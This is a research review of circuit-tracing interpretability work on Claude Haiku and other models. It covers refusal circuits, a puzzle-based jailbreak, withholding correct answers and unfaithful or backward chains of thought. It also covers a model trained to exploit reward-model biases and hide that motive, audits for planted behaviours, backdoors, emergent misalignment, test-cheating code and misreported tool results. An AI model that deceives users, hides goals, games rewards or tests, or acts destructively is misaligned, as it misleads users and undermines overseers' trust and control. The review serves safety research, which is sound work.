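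The researchers placed this circuit in the wider model using the transcoder's global weights, which estimate how strongly features affect one another across many texts rather than on one prompt. They traced connections backward from a general "harmful request" feature to features for particular harms, such as assassination and blackmail, and forward to refusal features in deeper layers. They also computed attribution graphs for 200 varied prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and these had strong global connections to one another. The ranking covers far more kinds of harm than the bleach prompt, but it is weaker evidence of cause than the suppression tests because it comes from the graphs alone.

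These features fall loosely into several groups according to what they write to the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had found that refusal depended on one direction in the residual stream in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Both results could be true, because dozens of features can differ in most respects and still all push the residual stream partly in the same direction. Removing that direction would then disable them together. Lindsey and colleagues didn't test whether this happens in Haiku.

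The features for particular harms are active mostly in ordinary text like that used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The general "harmful request" features are active mostly in conversations, when a user asks for something harmful or inappropriate. The researchers therefore propose that Haiku learned about many separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, connected them to a general signal for refusal. They also report that transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. This is weak support, because a transcoder trained on few examples of refusal is unlikely to form features for it, whether or not the model has them. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning would be a better test.

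*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a similar arrangement in an open model, Gemma-2-2b-it. The post uses three prompts that the model answered but nearly refused, including a harmless question about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium. For that prompt, a feature for infectious disease can trigger refusal. In both models, features for specific dangers can drive refusal. The overall chain is roughly what one would expect in a model trained this way, but the suppressed warning takes an unexpected form.

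### A disguised request

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Lindsey and colleagues studied one that partly worked on Haiku. The user hid a dangerous word in a puzzle and asked about the thing the word named. Haiku solved the puzzle, wrote the word, and began to comply, then refused after one sentence. When the user asked the same question openly, Haiku refused immediately.

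The graph showed that Haiku wrote the hidden word without first working out what it meant. Separate groups of features each promoted one or more letters, and their effects combined only in the output probabilities. No feature for the word's meaning was involved, so nothing triggered a refusal before Haiku wrote it. Haiku also had about a 10% chance of getting the end of the word wrong, which fits this account. In the rhyming couplet, by contrast, the model represented "rabbit" seven words before writing it.

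Once the word was part of the text, Haiku could process it like any other word. Features for the topic and for a request for instructions both became active, but the model failed to combine them into a request for instructions on that topic. The two most relevant harm features reached only about 30% and 10% of their levels in the openly worded version.

The researchers tested this explanation by activating a feature for the combined idea at the word itself, which tended to make Haiku refuse immediately. Activating a more general feature for the topic, over a wide range of strengths, raised the probability of an immediate refusal only from almost zero to 6%. The difference suggests that refusal depends on what the user wants done, not just on whether the topic is dangerous.

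The combined feature became active on its own once Haiku had restated the request in its reply. The refusal features were then active too, but they competed with features for continuing the sentence, and Haiku was unlikely to stop mid-sentence. At the end of the sentence, features for a new sentence and for harmful requests together promoted "However", and Haiku began to refuse.

This last step is only partly explained. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features while holding attention fixed, Haiku still refused, though without "However". When they let attention change too, Haiku kept complying. The important effect of a new sentence must therefore be on where the model attends, which the attribution graph leaves out. The graph also contains only active features, so it could not show why the refusal features were inactive earlier. The researchers had to look for those features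 separately and guess at the reason.

In this jailbreak, Haiku initially complied because it failed to put two pieces of information together. Nothing in the case suggests that it had recognised the request and was willing to help. Lindsey and colleagues expect other jailbreaks to work through other mechanisms.

### Wrong answers after a stated harmful purpose

Refusal features can also change answers when Haiku doesn't refuse. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions, each with two options. When the researchers added a statement before each question that the user meant to do harm with the answer, Haiku's accuracy fell to 48.1%. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings presented at a lab meeting.

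The statement didn't seem to change which answer the model represented as true. A feature that is normally active on correct answers was still more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one in about 93% of cases. The attention heads that normally pick out the correct option no longer attended to it reliably, which didn't fit the explanation that a later part of the model reversed the choice.

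An attention head scores each earlier token by the dot product of two lists of numbers, a query at the attending token and a key at the earlier one. Both are sums of contributions from features, so the score is a sum of contributions from pairs of features. Normally, a feature for needing an answer contributes to the query and a "correct answer" feature contributes to the key, and the pair raises the score. After a statement of harmful intent, a refusal feature also contributes to the query. The researchers call it "refuse and redirect" because it is usually active when the model turns a harmful request towards something safer. It lowers the score when paired with features for harm in the key.

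To use invented numbers, suppose the first pair adds 3 to the correct option's score and 1 to the wrong option's. If the correct option looks more harmful, the second pair might subtract 2.5 from its score and 0.2 from the wrong option's. The totals are then 0.5 and 0.8, so the head selects the wrong option even though the model still represents the other one as correct.

When the researchers suppressed the "refuse and redirect" feature, accuracy rose to 93%. Making the wrong option look more harmful also raised accuracy, to 81%. But making the correct option look less harmful did not work consistently, so the researchers have not captured the whole mechanism. Several other harm features may have kept accuracy low.

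Anthropic describes this as withholding and asks whether it is strategic. Guessing between two options would give 50% accuracy, while a model that reliably picked the wrong answer to frustrate a harmful user would score close to zero. Haiku could still be withholding the answer consistently on about half of the questions, but the muddled attention scores fit interference from a refusal mechanism at least as well as they fit a deliberate choice.

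The base model answered every question correctly with or without the statement, so the effect must come from later training. The researchers don't know whether that training created the mechanism or extended an existing one to new situations.

### Three explanations of a calculation

A chain of thought is the steps a language model writes out before its final answer. It often improves the answer, and people read it as an explanation of how the model got there. Earlier research had shown that these explanations can be unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Haiku for the difference between faithful and unfaithful explanations by comparing three maths problems that all led it to write the digit 8 at an important step.

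Each problem asked for floor(5x), which is 5 times x rounded down to a whole number. In one, x was the square root of 0.64, which is easy to work out. In the other two, it was the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. In two of the three prompts, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and gotten 4.

| | Square root | Cosine, no suggestion | Cosine, with a suggestion |
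|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | floor(5 × √0.64) | floor(5 × cos 23423) | floor(5 × cos 23423) |
| Answer suggested by the user | 4 | none | 4 |
| Value Haiku wrote for x | 0.8 | −0.8939 | 0.8 |
| Source of the 8 in the graph | The square root of 64 | Apparently a guess | 4 divided by 5 |
| Haiku's final answer | 4 | −5 | 4 |
| Correct answer | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The written working for the square root matches the graph. Features for 64 and for taking a square root activate a feature for 8, which promotes that digit. The user's suggestion was also correct, but Haiku's calculation didn't depend on it.

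Without a suggested answer, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator to find the cosine, though it had none. In the graph, only general features for numbers of this kind lead to the digit, and there is no sign of a calculation. The researchers call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making statements without regard for whether they are true. They can't rule out a calculation that the transcoder missed. Haiku might also have made its guess less arbitrary by favouring digits common in cosines, which are more often close to 1 or −1 than to 0.

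In the last case the researchers found what they call motivated reasoning, meaning that the model fits its steps to an answer it already has. Before it gave a value for the cosine, Haiku had written that it would multiply the value by 5. The graph for the next digit contains features for the user's 4, for the 5 and for dividing by 5. These activate a feature for 4/5 = 0.8, which promotes "8". Haiku was in effect solving

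5x = 4, so x = 4/5 = 0.8

The model then presented the steps in the opposite order. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied this by 5 and concluded that the user's answer was correct. Its response doesn't show that it got 0.8 from the answer it was supposed to be checking.

The cosine is actually about 0.755, so five times it is about 3.78, which rounds down to the correct answer of 3. Haiku's probabilities for the first decimal digit show how strongly the suggestion influenced it. Haiku gave 67% to "8" and 13% to "9", either of which leads to 4, and only 1.5% to "7", the correct digit.

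The researchers suppressed each of the five groups of features in turn, and the probability of "8" fell to 9% or less every time. In three of the five tests, the most likely digit became "4", perhaps because the model now used the user's number without dividing it. These tests support the main steps of the circuit in Haiku itself.

Another test changed the number the user suggested. For the cosine, Haiku's working always ended at the suggested answer. When the user claimed to have got 1, for instance, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.2. For the square root, Haiku kept to 0.8 and reached 4 whatever the user had suggested, sometimes after checking its work again. Like the "@@" test of line breaking, this test changes only the prompt, so it is strong evidence that the cosine value depended on the suggestion. Anyone with access to the model could have found this dependence without circuit tracing,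 but the graph also shows the intermediate division, which explains how the suggestion produced that particular false value.

This result confirmed something Lindsey and colleagues already suspected. They had chosen a problem that Haiku couldn't solve and given it an answer to aim for, so the case doesn't show that the method would detect false reasoning in a conversation where nobody suspected it. They call the example somewhat artificial.

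The case establishes that Haiku reasoned backward on this problem, but the graph doesn't show why it used the suggestion at all, which is the question that matters most for safety. The method holds attention fixed, so it shows that the 4 came from the user's message but not what made the model attend to it. The cause might be features for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, or features for using any hint in a problem, which would be much less worrying. Lindsey and colleagues mention both possibilities, and their evidence doesn't favour either.

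### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from circuits

Nobody could inspect every chain of thought by hand in this way. Lindsey and colleagues suggested looking for signs of unfaithful reasoning shared by many prompts, so that a program could detect them. Later researchers have tried this with open models.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) introduced CRV, a first attempt to detect mistakes in a model's reasoning from its attribution graphs. CRV computes a graph for each step of the model's working and describes it in numbers, such as how many features are active and how densely they are connected. A classifier then uses those numbers to predict whether the step is correct. The premise is that sound and faulty reasoning leave different patterns in the graph, even if nobody has identified the circuits behind them. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*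 (2026) applies a related idea to models that answer from retrieved documents, and reports that the graphs behind correct answers tend to be deeper and better connected, while those behind unfaithful answers are more fragmented.

A correct step can still be unfaithful, as the cosine step would have been if the user had happened to suggest the right answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CIE-Scorer, a program that tests for faithfulness rather than correctness. It compares a model's written reasoning with a simplified trace of its computation.

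To reduce the cost of tracing, the program first selects a few tokens in each sentence. It prefers tokens where the model was uncertain and where substituting another token changes the rest of the sentence and what the model would write next. It traces a small circuit for these tokens and compresses it into a list of numbers. A second list for the same sentence comes from the average of the model's activity in one middle layer. The program now has two versions of the whole chain of thought, each consisting of one list per sentence and a set of links between sentences. It measures how far apart they are by looking for the matching of sentences that gives the smallest total of

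α × (difference in links)² + (1 − α) × (difference in lists)²

where α sets the relative weight of the two terms. A total above a chosen threshold counts as unfaithful. The researchers trained the program on labelled examples so that faithful reasoning would give a small total and unfaithful reasoning a large one.

They tested it on reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and compared it with CRV and with a language model that judged only the written reasoning.

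| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Language model as judge | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 69% | 53% | Ran out of memory |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 78% | 61% | 68% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 77% | 74% | 63% |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 78% | 70% | Ran out of memory |

The figures are accuracies, and a second table in the paper swaps the results for algebra and biomedicine. CIE-Scorer did best on all four sets, though on algebra the judge came close without using information from inside the model. Removing the part of the program that encodes the circuits' structure lowered accuracy by an average of ten points, so the traced circuits seem to help.

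The detector's results also varied with the kind of unfaithful reasoning. When the reasoning was written to justify an answer fixed in advance, as in Haiku's motivated case, the sentences' lists differed more than the links did. The links differed more when each step seemed sensible but the chain didn't properly connect the question to the answer.

A detector with 78% accuracy still misjudges more than one chain in five. It also has trouble outside the subject it was trained on, so it has not learned a general sign of unfaithful reasoning, if one exists. A version trained on biomedicine worked about as well on logic as one trained on logic. But when either the training or the test questions were algebra, the detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, usually fell to less than half its normal value.

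The labels are a more basic problem. Human annotators assigned them using set criteria for unfaithful reasoning, and they couldn't see the model's computation either, so the accuracies measure how often the program agrees with the annotators. The best reason to use circuits is that they might expose a false explanation that would convince a careful reader, but a benchmark labelled this way would count such a detection as an error. Shen and colleagues also call one side of their comparison external, although it comes from the model's activity while processing the text. Their program compares two descriptions of the model's internal state, after training one to differ from the other wherever annotators had found a problem.

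### What makes a reasoning model write "Wait"

Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. Their reasoning often includes the word "Wait", which looks like a sign that the model has noticed a possible mistake. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, traced what produces the word in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the written reasoning of a much larger model.

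The researchers wanted to isolate what this training had changed. They trained small transcoders, called adapters, to supply the difference between the MLPs of the two models:

original MLP(x) + adapter(x) ≈ reasoning model's MLP(x)

Each of the about 229,000 adapter features represents something that the reasoning training added or altered. A language model classified a sample of them and labeled only 8.6% as obviously connected with reasoning, and 37% as concerning technical subjects such as mathematics and code.

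In the main example, the model had to add up the number bases that satisfy a condition. It correctly found 21 and 49, gave their sum as 70, and then wrote "Wait". In the graph, the word came mainly from features that promote expressions of hesitation. Those features received little input from other adapter features, except some that are active on the prompt's formatting. Neither the answer "70" nor any adapter feature for checking or uncertainty contributed noticeably. The graphs looked similar when the model wrote "Wait" partway through its working, and when a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused it.

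Hu and colleagues then identified all the features of these two kinds, 5,623 in total or 2.4% of the adapter. Removing them cut occurrences of the word "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and shortened the average response from about 7,800 tokens to 3,500. This result follows partly from how the features were chosen, since the researchers had selected most of them for promoting words such as "wait". In a more informative reverse test, they added the features to a version of the reasoning model that has the original MLPs and almost never hesitates.

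| Features added | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Formatting features only | 0.2 |
| Hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| Both | 8.2 |

Most of the hesitation therefore seems to depend on a signal that is present in every prompt, whatever the model has written so far.

Removing the features from the model with the adapter made its responses less than half as long, while its accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks. On AIME25, a set of difficult competition problems, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%, so some of the hesitation may help on hard problems. Suppressing the same features in the reasoning model itself also shortened responses, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy.

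These results do not rule out that the model checks its work before writing "Wait". The adapter graphs show only the changes that training made to the MLPs. If the original model could already detect a doubtful step, and training only connected that ability to the word "Wait", the detection would not appear in the graph as a feature. This possibility fits Hu and colleagues' finding that the hesitation features draw mostly on representations the original model already had. The graphs also omit changes to attention. Finally, the evidence comes from one small model trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and such a model could easily learn to write "Wait" without detecting the problems that might have prompted the larger model to write it.

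## A controlled experiment: tracing a hidden motive that researchers had trained in

The graph for the cosine problem showed that Haiku worked backward from the user's answer, but not why. Nobody knew what motive Haiku had, if any, so nobody could tell whether the graph had missed one. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had trained a motive into a version of Haiku. Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained flaw a model organism, by analogy with the animals that biologists breed to study a disease. Lindsey and colleagues traced this model's circuits, and it was their only case study in which they could compare a disposition in the graph with a known answer.

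### How Marks and colleagues built the model

The motive concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. The training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers train the reward model to imitate human judgement, but it makes mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of writing better answers.

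The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, or biases, according to Anthropic's summary of the project, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One was that reward models gave high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. The researchers first trained Haiku on fictional documents in which scientists at the University of Oxford had discovered these biases. At this stage they trained Haiku only to predict the next word, and none of the documents was written as a conversation.

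Next, the researchers trained Haiku to act on 47 of the biases. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for the desired behaviour. They held out the other five and never rewarded Haiku for acting on them. Haiku would readily admit that it wanted a high score, so they also trained it to keep this secret, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

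The finished model also exploited the five held-out biases and new ones that the researchers described in a prompt. The 52 biases have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly reward them, so Anthropic concludes that the model exploits them to get a high score.

That conclusion is plausible, but the model might instead have learned a broader habit of following any preference it reads about. Hoffend, a student working independently, tested this possibility on a replica of the model from Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They had trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on the same fictional documents and then trained it to exploit most of the biases.

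In *When are concealment features learned*, Hoffend told this copy that reward models, peer reviewers or ordinary readers preferred a certain style. Its answers matched the stated preference 80.0% of the time for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for ordinary readers. The test is crude, because the scoring program counted any answer with more than three line breaks as using bullet points, and Hoffend did not test the copy without a stated preference. The results therefore give only slight reason to doubt that reward models have a special influence on the copy's behaviour. The held-out biases are good evidence that many of the original model's odd behaviours share a cause, but the model's exact goal is less certain.

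### The blind audit

Before the circuit study, Anthropic had asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with the model. The teams knew nothing about how Marks and colleagues had trained it, and they had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other bad behaviours with the same cause.

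The teams chatted with the model and noted its quirks. When asked to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. The teams also wrote the start of an answer for it, worded as if the model were planning what to leave out, and it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. Some teams used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious concepts.

Three of the four teams found the cause and identified the biases. Their breakthrough was finding the fictional documents in the training data, which let them read the full list of biases or ask the model what it knew about them. The fourth team had no access to the training data.

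On the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then searched through the active features. Anthropic later found that an ordinary semantic search, which looks for texts with a similar meaning, found the documents just as well when given the same sentence, although the feature search had first looked like a way to extract knowledge that the model was hiding.

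The features were more useful when the investigation started from a strange answer. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, searching the training data for similar text returned only more recipes. The features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model biases, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the chocolate. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and doesn't expect a real flaw to come with a small set of documents explaining it.

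### A feature active in every conversation

Anthropic published the audit two weeks before the circuit-tracing papers, and none of the auditing teams had attribution graphs. The circuit study was not blind, because Lindsey, Ameisen and Batson had co-written the audit paper and knew the model's motive.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a new cross-layer transcoder on this model, with 10 million features instead of the 30 million used for ordinary Haiku. They trained it only on pretraining text, including the fictional documents, and left out all conversations. The transcoder could therefore learn a feature for the biases as the documents described them, but its training data included no examples of the model acting on them.

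One feature represented the biases. In pretraining text, it was active almost only in passages that mentioned the Oxford study or the biases the study describes. The researchers then formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations, each with a user's message and the start of the assistant's reply. The feature was active in all 100. Without this formatting, it was active in only one, "Write a poem about a rainy day in Paris", and one of the biases concerns poems.

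Five other features seemed related, although the texts that activated them were harder to interpret. The researchers identified them partly from the words they promoted, such as words about voting or safe drinking water, and partly from the strong input they received from the first feature. Each was active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and at most 3% of the unformatted prompts.

The transcoder was not trained on any conversations, so its training can't explain why the first feature responds to that format. The link between conversations and the biases must come from the model's own activity. But a transcoder is less accurate on text unlike its training data, such as these conversations. The feature's activity alone therefore can't show that the model uses the feature, so the interventions matter more here than in most of the other case studies.

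### Three biased answers

The first traced answer was to a request for a one-line poem. The model wrote the poem, then added a second verse about having written it. This was one of the held-out biases, so no one had trained the model to do it. The researchers traced the graph back from "And", the first word of the added verse.

In this graph, the bias features get most of their input from features for conversations and AI assistants. The bias features and a group of poetry features together activate features for adding a note to a text that seems complete, and these promote the opening "And now". So the signal for the biases is present from the start, and the subject of the request helps determine which bias the model acts on.

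The second request was for a list of top law schools. After the list, the model changed the subject and told the user either to call 9-1-1, the US emergency number, if they witnessed a crime, or to vote. The advice to call 9-1-1 was another held-out bias, while the advice to vote was one the researchers had trained in. The graph has the same structure, with law features in place of poetry features. The law and bias features together promote phrases such as "remember" and "by the way", and activate features for reporting to the authorities and for civic participation.

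In the third case, the researchers asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, and the model answered "Chocolate", which reflected another trained bias. They tested all these answers by setting the bias features to negative values in the model itself.

| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Before | With bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse about the poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
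| Telling the user to call 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| One-word soup ingredient | Yes | Chocolate | Vegetables |

The two law percentages come from 50 sampled responses, so 49 of the 50 originally contained one of the biased endings and only three did after suppression. For the poem, Lindsey and colleagues also report that the model adds the verse in about 85% of sampled responses, but they don't explain why this is so much higher than the 48% in the intervention test.

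The poem is probably the best evidence that the motive affects the answer. The researchers had chosen some of the related features because they promote words about voting or emergency calls. If the suppressed group included those features, suppressing it would make such words less likely almost by definition. None of the features' reported word effects involved poetry, so the drop from 48% to 12% is harder to explain this way.

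The researchers also intervened strongly, setting the features to −10 times their normal value for the poem and the law schools, compared with −2 times for the Texas features in the Dallas example. They report no comparison in which they suppressed unrelated features equally hard. However, the poem result doesn't look like general damage to the model. Suppressing the bias features raised the probability that the model ended its answer after the poem from 23% to 73%, and ending there is a sensible response to the request.

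In the chocolate graph, the path from the bias features was weak. Features for herbs and other aromatic ingredients promoted "chocolate" more strongly and directly, without input from the bias features, even though these ingredient features are normally active in recipes unrelated to chocolate. Training had evidently given the model a simple habit of mentioning chocolate whenever the subject was cooking, alongside the general tendency to aim for high scores from reward models.

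Suppressing the bias features still changed the model's most likely answer from "chocolate" to "vegetables", so the weaker path had some influence. But "chocolate" started with a probability of only 49%, and pushing features below zero does more than remove their usual contribution. The graph therefore shows how much each path normally matters better than the intervention does.

The difference between the soup and the poem also affects how to look for a motive. When training has directly rewarded a behaviour, the model can produce it mostly out of habit, so tracing it may reveal little about the motive. The held-out behaviours depended more clearly on the bias features because training had never rewarded them separately. However, an auditor of an ordinary production model wouldn't have a list of behaviours held out of its training.

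### What the researchers already knew

In this case, the circuit study mostly confirmed what the researchers expected. They had written the biases, trained the model to exploit them and fed documents describing them to the transcoder. The audit had already found features for the biases and shown that those features affected the model's recipes.

Lindsey and colleagues had assumed that the features representing the model's goal would be active only where the goal was relevant, for instance in a recipe that could include chocolate. Instead, the features were active in every formatted conversation they tested, whatever the subject. They list this among the unexpected high-level mechanisms, next to rhyme planning. It seems closer to an unforeseen form of an expected mechanism, since they expected the model to represent the biases but misjudged how widely it would do so. The direct habit behind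 the chocolate answer is a smaller surprise of the same kind, and researchers testing only for the motive could easily have missed it.

The researchers think the constant activity most likely arose during later training, when the assistant learned to please reward models. Linking the biases to every conversation may have been the simplest way for training to produce the desired answers. They didn't measure the feature in the model before that training, which would have tested this explanation. The fictional documents were about AI models, so they might already have created part of the link.

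The choice of biases may also help explain why the motive was constantly active. The 52 biases cover subjects from recipes to law, so at least one probably applies in many conversations. Training would be less likely to make a motive constantly active if it rarely mattered. The result shows that a planted motive can become part of how a model represents its role as an assistant, but other motives might appear only under particular conditions.

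### Auditing the Assistant role

Lindsey and colleagues suggest using this discovery to audit other models. Their idea is to examine the features and circuits tied to conversations between a user and the assistant, since these may reveal the model's most deeply ingrained characteristics. One simple way to find such features would be to compare how often each is active with and without the conversation format:

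difference = share of conversations − share of unformatted prompts

The main bias feature would score 99 percentage points (100% − 1%). Of the five related features, three would score above 80 points, one about 68 and one about 18. An auditor could make this comparison without an attribution graph or a suspicion about a particular behaviour. It would have put the main bias feature near the top of the list even if the auditor had never seen the model add chocolate to anything.

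But the list would also contain many other features. Any model needs to represent that it is in a conversation, and in ordinary Haiku, conversation features feed into the "can't answer" features by default. Lindsey and colleagues don't say how many features were active in all 100 conversations, so we don't know how long an auditor would have to search or how many features unrelated to the hidden motive would look suspicious.

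An auditor would also have to recognise the motive from the texts that activate the feature. That was easy here because the transcoder's training data included documents that described the biases in plain language. If a model picked up a motive from rewards alone, there might be no such documents, and the relevant feature could be much harder to name. Even a clearly labelled feature might show only that the model has learned about something, so the auditor would still have to intervene on the feature to establish that it changes what the model does.

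The replication on Llama came close to testing the proposal. Sheshadri and colleagues added up each feature's activity at the token marking the assistant's turn, then examined the 20 most active features. They used a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the fictional documents. One of the 20 features was active both on those documents and where the model exploited a bias, for example by giving a country's population in brackets or recommending a film.

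In the original Llama, the same feature was active mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms and some discussions of machine learning. An auditor who labelled it from those texts would have had little reason to suspect it. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew what the model was doing, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know.

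Another way to shorten the list is to compare the model before and after the problematic training and select the features whose activity differs most. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI used this approach to study models that had become misaligned after fine-tuning. The comparison would remove the many features that every assistant needs, but it requires an earlier version of the model without the problem.

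### Planted behaviours in other models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of whether features help auditors. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a hidden preference for Russia's interests. They made four versions of each, or 56 models in total. The versions differed in whether the model learned the behaviour from documents describing it or from example conversations, and in whether its training against confessing was weaker or stronger. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

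Sparse autoencoders gave the agent little benefit overall. They helped most clearly with one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs without the autoencoder features and in eight with them, because features for regulation and AI governance led it to ask about those subjects. Two tools that only prompted the model in many different ways did better, with the behaviour identified in 15 of 16 runs.

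In another model, the active features were relevant but the agent failed to use them. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. The active features included one for the format of competitive programming problems, yet the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. A person or a more capable agent might have made the connection.

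The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Among models with the weaker training against confession, five tools that use the model's internal activity raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on those trained from documents, but made almost no difference on those trained from conversations. Where the training against confession was stronger, the tools slightly lowered success on both kinds of model. This supports the concern that written descriptions made the reward-model motive unusually easy to find.

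These figures can change when the tools improve. One of the five was steering, which pushed the model's activity towards honesty to make it reveal its behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved version found the planted behaviour about 83% to 91% of the time on two groups of document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. This is encouraging for auditing with access to a model's internals, but steering doesn't identify the circuit behind a behaviour. *AuditBench* didn't trace circuits either. Its agent was given information about which features were active, but not how they affected one another.

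Studies that do trace planted circuits often use a backdoor, a much simpler behaviour in which a model gives a particular response only when its input contains a trigger. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with up to 7 billion parameters to repeat a hateful sentence whenever they saw a special tag. They cite an earlier attempt to locate backdoors in attention heads. That method could remove more than 90% of the triggered responses in the best case, but it didn't work consistently across different backdoors.

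Masiak and colleagues got better results by changing how they trained the backdoor. They put everything the models learned into an adapter, a small set of added weights, and allowed only a few of its units to be active on each token. They then searched for a circuit within the adapter. Removing the circuit had to stop the backdoor completely on the test prompts, and removing the rest of the adapter had to leave the backdoor working. On further prompts containing the tag, removing the circuit stopped the response at least 99.9% of the time.

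The same search worked badly on ordinary adapters, where the circuits covered half or more of the adapter and were no more specific to the backdoor than random sets of the same size. A developer could use the special adapter for future fine-tuning, but it can't reveal what earlier training put into an existing model's ordinary weights. The backdoor, a fixed response to a fixed tag, is also far simpler than a motive that leads to chocolate in one conversation and voting advice in another.

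Even a simple trigger can be hard to detect without tracing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a backdoor that makes a model switch to French. The model needed the trigger's signal in its middle layers to produce French, but language probes still classified the text there as English. An auditor looking only for signs of French in those layers would have missed the trigger.

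*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) uses attribution graphs to study models that withhold information because a user told them to. The reason for their deception is in the prompt, unlike the reward-model motive, which the model acquired in training and had also learned to hide.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied a broader disposition that no one had specified. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, each on one of three kinds of bad advice: harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions for extreme sports. All three then gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

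The researchers ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far each moved the original model's activity in a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model, and did the same with random sets of heads from the same layers.

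| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The figures come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, and another language model judged the answers. Many misaligned answers remained in the medical copy, so these heads are not the whole mechanism. But the random sets had much less effect, so the selected heads probably contribute to the disposition. An attribution graph would miss any change training made to where these heads attend.

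## Internal analyses of later production models

Since the Haiku study, Anthropic has used its interpretability tools to investigate newer models before releasing them. It has published some of the results in system cards, which describe how it tested each model. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes attribution graphs for two puzzling errors. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) lists several methods for studying the model's internals, but not attribution graphs. Mythos Preview only just counts as a production model, because Anthropic offered it to a limited group of partners for cyber defence. The internal analyses also used early versions of the model.

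Most of the evidence in the two cards comes from steering the model or observing which features are active, and neither method traces a circuit. Anthropic also fine-tunes a copy of each model to read the activity at a single token and describe it in ordinary language. It first called this tool an activation oracle, then an activation verbaliser. When researchers gave it Opus 4.6's activity at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it described a children's rhyme that would probably end with a rabbit. This resembles the planning in Haiku, but the description also contained a close paraphrase of the line. Because the verbaliser is itself a language model, it could produce "rabbit" after recovering "carrot", even if Opus 4.6 had not planned the rhyme. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can contain invented details, and relies mainly on concepts that appear in them consistently.

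| Behaviour | Model | How Anthropic first noticed it | Internal evidence | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting a tool's result | Opus 4.6 | Automated behavioural tests | Attribution graph | None reported |
| Writing an answer it has just rejected | Opus 4.6 | Review of training transcripts | Attribution graph | None reported |
| Replying in an unexpected language | Opus 4.6 | The replies | Active feature, verbaliser | None reported |
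| Recognising a test | Both | The model's written reasoning | Directions from paired prompts | Steering |
| Destructive actions in coding work | Mythos Preview | Coding sessions | Features, emotion and personality directions | Steering |
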